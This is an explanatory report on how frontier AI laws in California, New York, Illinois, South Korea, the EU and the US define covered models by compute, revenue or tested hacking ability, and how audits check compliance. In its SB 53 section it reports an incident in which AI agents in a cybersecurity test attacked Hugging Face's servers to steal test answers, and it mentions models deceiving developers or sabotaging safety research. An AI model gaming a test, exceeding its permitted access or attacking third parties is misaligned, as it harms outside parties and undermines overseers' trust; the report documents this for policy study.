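# Defining covered frontier AI models and verifying compliance through independent audits

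## What makes an AI model covered, and what an audit can check

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws and voluntary programmes for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of companies build. The rules aim mainly at rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, codes and industry proposals and found four duties in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and takes measures to reduce them.

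Coverage is whether a rule on frontier AI applies to a given model or company, and conduct is whether a covered developer does what the rule requires. The evidence for coverage may be a count of arithmetic operations or a revenue figure, while the evidence for conduct is more likely to be test records, access logs and the minutes of a release decision. An auditor can notice that a covered developer skipped its tests, but nobody sends an auditor to a company that has wrongly concluded that the rule does not apply to it, so bad conduct there can go undetected, however serious it is.

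### Four ways to decide coverage

A model or company can be designated as covered based on training compute, tested capability, company size or a regulator's case-by-case judgement. Many laws combine two or more of these criteria.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Laws that rely on it usually set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days at that speed to reach 10^26. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

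Compute is only a rough measure of danger, though. Better training methods could give frontier abilities to smaller models, as CSIS points out, while models just above the threshold might run for months without a serious incident. A fixed threshold can therefore become too high or too low over time. The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models are covered. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover roughly six times as many models as one of 10^26.

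A capability threshold more directly measures what lawmakers worry about. A model is covered if tests show that it can, for example, find and exploit software flaws without expert help, whatever its size. But somebody has to run the tests, which require a finished or nearly finished model. Results also depend on the testers' effort, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in getting a low score.

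Company size is the easiest trigger to verify, because revenue already appears in a company's accounts. A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the cost of compliance and applies only to firms that can afford it. But a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Some legislators have proposed using spending instead. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous twelve months. CSIS interprets these thresholds as an attempt to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that purportedly cost only $6 million.

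A regulator that decides case by case can cover models that a fixed formula would miss. For example, the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. But a company cannot be sure in advance whether it will be covered, and the regulator needs information about the models and staff who can assess them. California's legislators considered and dropped a proposal that would have let the state's attorney general warn the legislature about dangerous smaller developers, but covering those developers would have required a new law. CSIS calls this route longer, "albeit more democratic".

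### Voluntary promises with legal force

A mandatory regime applies to every developer that meets its definition, and a public authority can act against those that break the rules. A voluntary regime covers only companies that join, such as the twenty AI companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also voluntarily agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release.

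Even if joining is optional, a company can be bound by what it says and signs afterwards. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission has for years brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertises a safety procedure and then ignores it runs a similar risk. If it sells shares to the public, investors misled by the statement may also sue. Contracts work more directly, because if a developer promises a customer or a government agency in writing that it will run certain tests and then doesn't, the other side can claim damages or end the deal.

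Under both routes, courts can enforce only the words the company chose, so a specific promise such as "We will test every model before release" is much easier to enforce than "we aim to follow best practice." Someone also has to notice the breach. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, an outside scorecard that CSIS cites, grades developers on how well they keep the Seoul commitments, but a bad grade brings only embarrassment, not a penalty. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

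### Evaluations, internal audits and independent audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit examines the organisation that developed the model, checking whether it ran the evaluations it promised, on the right version of the model, and acted on the results. Testing a model for hacking ability is therefore an evaluation, even when an independent laboratory does it. Writers often merge the two. CSIS, for example, uses "third-party evaluations" to cover both the model tests in the EU's code of practice and the compliance audits in Illinois's new law.

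In an internal audit, the company's own employees examine its work. Ideally, they had no part in the work under review and report to the board. They know the systems and can see documents that an outsider might not know to ask for, but they depend on the company for their salaries, and managers can shelve their findings. In an independent audit, an assessor with no stake in the result compares evidence with stated criteria and signs a conclusion.

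The financial audit is a familiar example. Suppose a furniture company reports sales of $80 million for the year. The auditor's criteria are the accounting standards that define when a sale counts. The company has too many invoices to read, 40,000 in all, so the auditor traces a sample of a few hundred to evidence from outside the sales department, such as delivery notes or bank payments. The auditor also tests the company's controls, which are safeguards that should catch errors in the invoices nobody sampled, such as a rule that a second person must approve every refund. The auditor then signs an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects, or explains why they are not. That opinion gives a high but limited degree of confidence in the accounts, which auditors call assurance, and does not cover the quality of the furniture.

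For an AI developer, the criterion might be a line in its frontier AI framework, the written procedures by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. For example, the framework might forbid release until staff have tested the final version for hacking ability and a named executive has approved the result. An auditor can compare the dates of testing, approval and release, confirm that customers received the tested version, and sample requests for access to the model's files to see whether the security rules worked. The auditor can also use computing or revenue records to check some coverage decisions. Auditors have a much harder time establishing that the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability, since AI testing has no settled counterpart to accounting standards. The developer also usually writes the framework, so it can receive a clean audit opinion for complying with lax rules.

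### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by capability, as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that a user could easily modify to reach that performance also qualified.

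Officials would have needed tests to apply this definition, and the same order told a federal standards agency to start writing guidance for those tests. In the meantime, the order used compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so even at the start the drafters did not treat one number as right for every kind of model. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters as well.

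The order did not set up any audit of these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The White House confirmed in a letter to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025), that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Its numerical threshold remained in use at the state level.

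The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) combined the same compute threshold with a cost threshold. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A fine-tuned version of a covered model, meaning one trained further on new data, also counted if the extra training used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. Because a model had to meet both thresholds, falling computing prices would gradually have left large models outside the law.

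SB 1047 would have set three separate checks on developers' conduct. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to review unredacted documents, list any noncompliance, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the report. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one.

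The bill also partly addressed the problem of criteria by requiring each developer to state the requirements of its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. Yet the audit was to cover the whole section of the bill, including its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An auditor can confirm from records that a test took place, but competent experts may disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, and an auditor's approval does not make that judgement more certain.

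Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill that September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and he did not mention the audit clause. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He is right about small models, and the same objection applies to every compute threshold since. His objection about use is less convincing for general-purpose models, because developers cannot know before release every setting in which customers will use them.

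### Where thresholds now apply

At least six jurisdictions have a threshold in force or due to take effect. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the consultancy KPMG. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reported in November that New York had begun to register companies before its law takes effect in 2027. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. States that share a threshold can still impose different duties. Connecticut uses the common thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for large developers, $500 million in yearly revenue, but Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* reports that its frontier provisions, in effect since October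 2026, require nothing of developers beyond whistleblower protections.

The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and penalise breaches began in August 2026, according to 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to 김, its safety duties apply only to a system that meets all three of these conditions: training compute of at least 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology, and a likelihood of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The operator of such a system must identify and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The law firm Baker Botts reports that official guidelines allow several methods of measuring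 compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs. The choice of method could determine whether a model near the compute threshold is covered.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the act took effect, the Korean government believed no existing model anywhere met the conditions. Yet the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all came out in 2025. If those estimates are right, either the government measured compute differently or the other two conditions excluded the models. Those two conditions give officials a lot of discretion. Enforcement is mild. The government can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order, and only up to 30 million won (about $20,300). It is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss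 of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

Australia may be the next country to require independent checks of frontier models. Its prime minister announced mandatory safeguards on 10 November 2026, including these checks and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government has not yet decided which companies and models the safeguards will cover.

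## California and New York: thresholds of computing power and revenue

California and New York both use 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue to decide who is covered. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. New York's governor signed a first version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then negotiated an amendment, S.8828, with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the substance of the first version with text taken largely from California's law.

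### Who is covered

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define foundation models and frontier models almost word for word the same. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

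A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. Because intention is enough, a company is covered from the first day of a large training run, months before it has a model to test. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its owner, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving its sales to one of them.

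Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The definitions are less clear when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company releases a model after 9.5 × 10^25 operations of training, and another downloads it and adds 10^25 of its own. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations, so on a plain reading neither is a frontier developer and neither has obligations under the law.

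### What each tier must do

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

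Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a narrower causal test for harm done by a person using a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and that those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

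Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten topics, including how they define dangerous capabilities, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. In their transparency reports, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

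The two states' framework requirements differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court might read New York's wording as requiring more specific promises. That would help anyone checking compliance, because some published frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example "we may also solicit external expert input".

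The states differ more in how they collect reports and punish violations:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
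| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

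In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law, but the penalty clauses do not apply to it. In California, however, employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation.

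The revenue threshold is therefore almost as important as the compute threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold only has to publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue stays in the lower tier. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 also stays there until January 2028, when it is first classed as large.

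The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The New York State Senate's original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), capped the penalty for a first violation at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and the penalty for later violations at 15%. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have risked $50 million for a first violation. The version that passed in June 2025 replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million, and the 2026 amendment reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

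### How to count training compute

Neither law prescribes a way to count operations. For a standard language model, engineers use this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

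For example, a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run, 10% below the threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. If this uses another 15% of the first run's total, or 1.35 × 10^25 operations, the combined total rises to 1.035 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

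Both laws count the computing power used for the original run together with that used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so later training can bring a model over the threshold. Without that clause, a developer could stop its first run just below 10^26 operations, call all later training an update and never reach the threshold. Later training can also add dangerous abilities. For instance, reinforcement learning on programming tasks can make a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, even when the first run used most of the compute.

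People applying the formula in good faith can reach different totals. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should use only those. If the model in the example activated a tenth of its parameters, its first run would use 9 × 10^24 operations. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the multiplier from six to eight, and the original example's first run from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The laws don't specify whether to count the repeated work, but they refer to the computing power that training used, which suggests counting it.

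Outsiders seldom know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so they have to estimate its training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold. If they average 38%, the total is about 9.8 × 10^25, just below it. An outsider's estimate of efficiency could easily be off by two percentage points, so near the threshold only the developer can count reliably.

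### How well compute tracks danger

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. In May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates placed three models above it, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so newer models may be missing only because outsiders can't estimate how much compute they used.

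*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. It is not among the three, so either its training used more compute than outsiders could establish, or a model can become a serious hacking risk without reaching 10^26 operations.

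Distillation can produce a capable model that falls below the computing threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, so the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of the threshold. New York's original bill covered every model distilled from a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that both chambers passed that June, covered only distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The amended law dropped distillation, and SB 53 does not mention it. A large frontier developer that distils its own model remains covered as a company, but the smaller model may not need its own transparency report.

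Training methods also improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained today with 10^26.

The third problem is that the laws don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers towards the 10^26 threshold. The same model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts and picks the best, or works as hundreds of copies at once. The threshold does include the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, so the laws partly account for this.

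*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, argued against defining coverage by compute alone. Still, for a law that mostly requires paperwork, getting early notice may justify a compute threshold that misses some dangerous models. Missing them would be much harder to defend if the same threshold decided which models needed permission to launch.

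### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company the main trigger for regulation. A rule might apply, for example, to any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper argues that many of the risks come from how a company works and not from any single model. Thieves might steal its research secrets, or its staff might give an unreleased model too much freedom inside the company. A trigger based on spending would also still work if training methods changed, and would exempt a university or small firm that trains a large model once that becomes cheap. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53.

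The main objection to revenue and spending thresholds is that smaller companies could also develop dangerous models. SB 53's findings acknowledge that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then require new legislation. A company that copies a known method can spend far less than the company that invented it, so a spending threshold could miss developers just as their models gain dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also questioned thresholds based only on a developer's general characteristics, such as its size.

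A company's spending on AI research is also harder to measure than the revenue in its accounts, because the total depends on what the company chooses to call research. If the same chips train models at night and serve customers by day, accountants can divide the cost in several defensible ways. An auditor could check the division only if the law specified how to make it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the rules should cover the company, and SB 53 partly does this by requiring a framework that deals with the company's security, internal use and management. Their case for using the company to decide when the rules apply is weaker. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a large company with a large model, which exempts a low-revenue company with a very large model and a high-revenue company with a small but dangerous one from those duties. Requiring only one of the two conditions would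 close much of that gap, but it would also bring in many companies that pose little risk.

### The developer counts and the developer files

In both states, the developer decides whether it is covered. A California company that calculates that its model used 9.9 × 10^25 operations does not have to show anyone the calculation or tell the state it made one. Covered companies send their incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Those reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies publish.

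New York goes a little further. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The new office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so competitors, journalists and employees can notice who is missing. A company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose itself after a hearing. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include training compute. The original 2025 bill would have required developers to report their total computing costs to the attorney general every year, which would at least have provided a figure to check against invoices.

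To keep its definitions from becoming outdated, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they will be covered, and that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

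These aims conflict. Compute gives early notice, for example, but outsiders can verify it only if they see the logs of the developer or its cloud provider. The department can only advise, so the thresholds can change only if the legislature passes another law. New York's office can write rules to implement the state's act, including new reporting requirements, and from 2028 its yearly reports may recommend changes to the act.

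### How New York lost its audit

The original RAISE bill of 27 March 2025 required a yearly independent audit of each large developer, on much the same terms as SB 1047. The first revision, S6953-A, kept the audit, but the second, S6953-B, removed it before either chamber had voted on the bill. Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, dates the revisions to 3 June and 9 June 2025. The New York State Senate passed S6953-B on 12 June.

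New York's RAISE Act did not require independent audits when it passed, but two accounts say it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the duties in the act that the governor signed that December. The NYU Stern Center wrote that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* correctly reports that the requirement survived in neither California nor New York.

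The 2026 amendment, S.8828, did not restore the audit requirement. It replaced the earlier article with a new one that requires neither annual audits nor a one-time audit. The new article mentions third parties in two places. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer uses them to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency reports must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently satisfy the second requirement by writing that none were. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* similarly criticizes the act for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion.

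California's legislators made a similar cut to SB 53. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Illinois has since adopted a yearly audit requirement, and a bill before the New York State Senate would add one to the RAISE Act. A third party would report each year on whether a large developer had followed its framework. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the original act, introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, and the Senate sent it to its technology committee, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026).

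### The first disputes under SB 53

With no auditor checking compliance, the first public accusation under SB 53 came from an advocacy group that could see only published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. That document, the Preparedness Framework, classifies dangerous abilities and sets safeguards. It called for protections against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, once a model reached high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these protections in place.

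OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but Nolan reported that the company also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

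OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere, but the company explained it in the same release that depended on it, so nobody could have held the company to that meaning beforehand. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor with access to the company's records could have established how staff understood the rule before the release and whether they followed it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

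Three months later, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that the framework explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also covers security, incident reporting, outside experts and how the company approves changes to it. The document evidently serves more than one law, because harmful manipulation is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks.

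OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the new document is legally the company's frontier AI framework, the attorney general may find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A misleading public statement about that promise could still violate SB 53.

In July 2026 a much more serious event showed the limits of incident reporting. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board connected with the attack and 700 took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB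 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

The law's definitions make that result plausible. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large autonomous cyberattack with no injuries can therefore fall outside every category, though a reporting system should collect this kind of early warning. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

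California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records that SB 53 does not require it to publish, but Bonta served this one only after the harm was public. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow the development of advanced AI and manage its risks more strictly.

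## The US executive order of June 2026: a classified threshold and a voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns defending computer networks against hackers who use AI, but Section 3 sets out a review of the most capable models before release. Under this federal scheme, an intelligence agency tests what models can do and decides which ones are covered, whereas California and New York rely on each developer to count its own training compute.

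According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order was a response to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The lobbying firm BGR says Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

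### Section 3, step by step

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to carry out Section 3. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tasks on which testers score each model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They then had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order's text, only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, however much compute its developer had used.

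The number of attempts that testers allow can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into any given test system on each attempt, and the threshold is half of the systems. With one attempt per system, the model will probably score about 30% and fall below the threshold. With ten independent attempts, its chance of breaking into each system at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so it will almost certainly be covered. A developer that doesn't know the procedure can't reproduce the result and has to ask the government, which may share its assessments "as appropriate".

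The Director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. This may cover only the threshold, and not the designation of each model, because the wording directly follows the clause on setting the threshold. BGR, however, reads it as giving the Director the final decision on which models are covered. The order provides no appeal under either reading and, under a standard closing clause, gives nobody a right they could enforce in court against the government.

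The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that handover, although press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public gets it. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 September, to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public in December.

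The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and no limit on their number. Its stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access would let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could use the same model to exploit them.

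Nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that ignores the review breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it creates substantial government machinery, including the NSA's tests. The government evaluates models under the order but does not audit companies, so nobody checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework or releases the version that the government tested.

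### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that officials presented the final version on 4 August to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

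Almost everything known about the contents comes from unnamed sources. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* on incident reporting, so many of these sources may be working from memory. The right-hand column below combines their statements from that article and Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents.

| | Signed order | August framework, according to unnamed sources |
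|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
| Definitions | Left to the NSA's classified tests | No clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk" |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who reviews | The federal government; the NSA Director makes the "determination" | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
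| When to submit | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

If these accounts are accurate, the framework's definition, unlike the order's, covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It also refers to national security risks in general, which could include biological weapons as well as hacking. The classified threshold may make the definition precise for officials, but evidently not for companies. One source summarised the definition to Axios as the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

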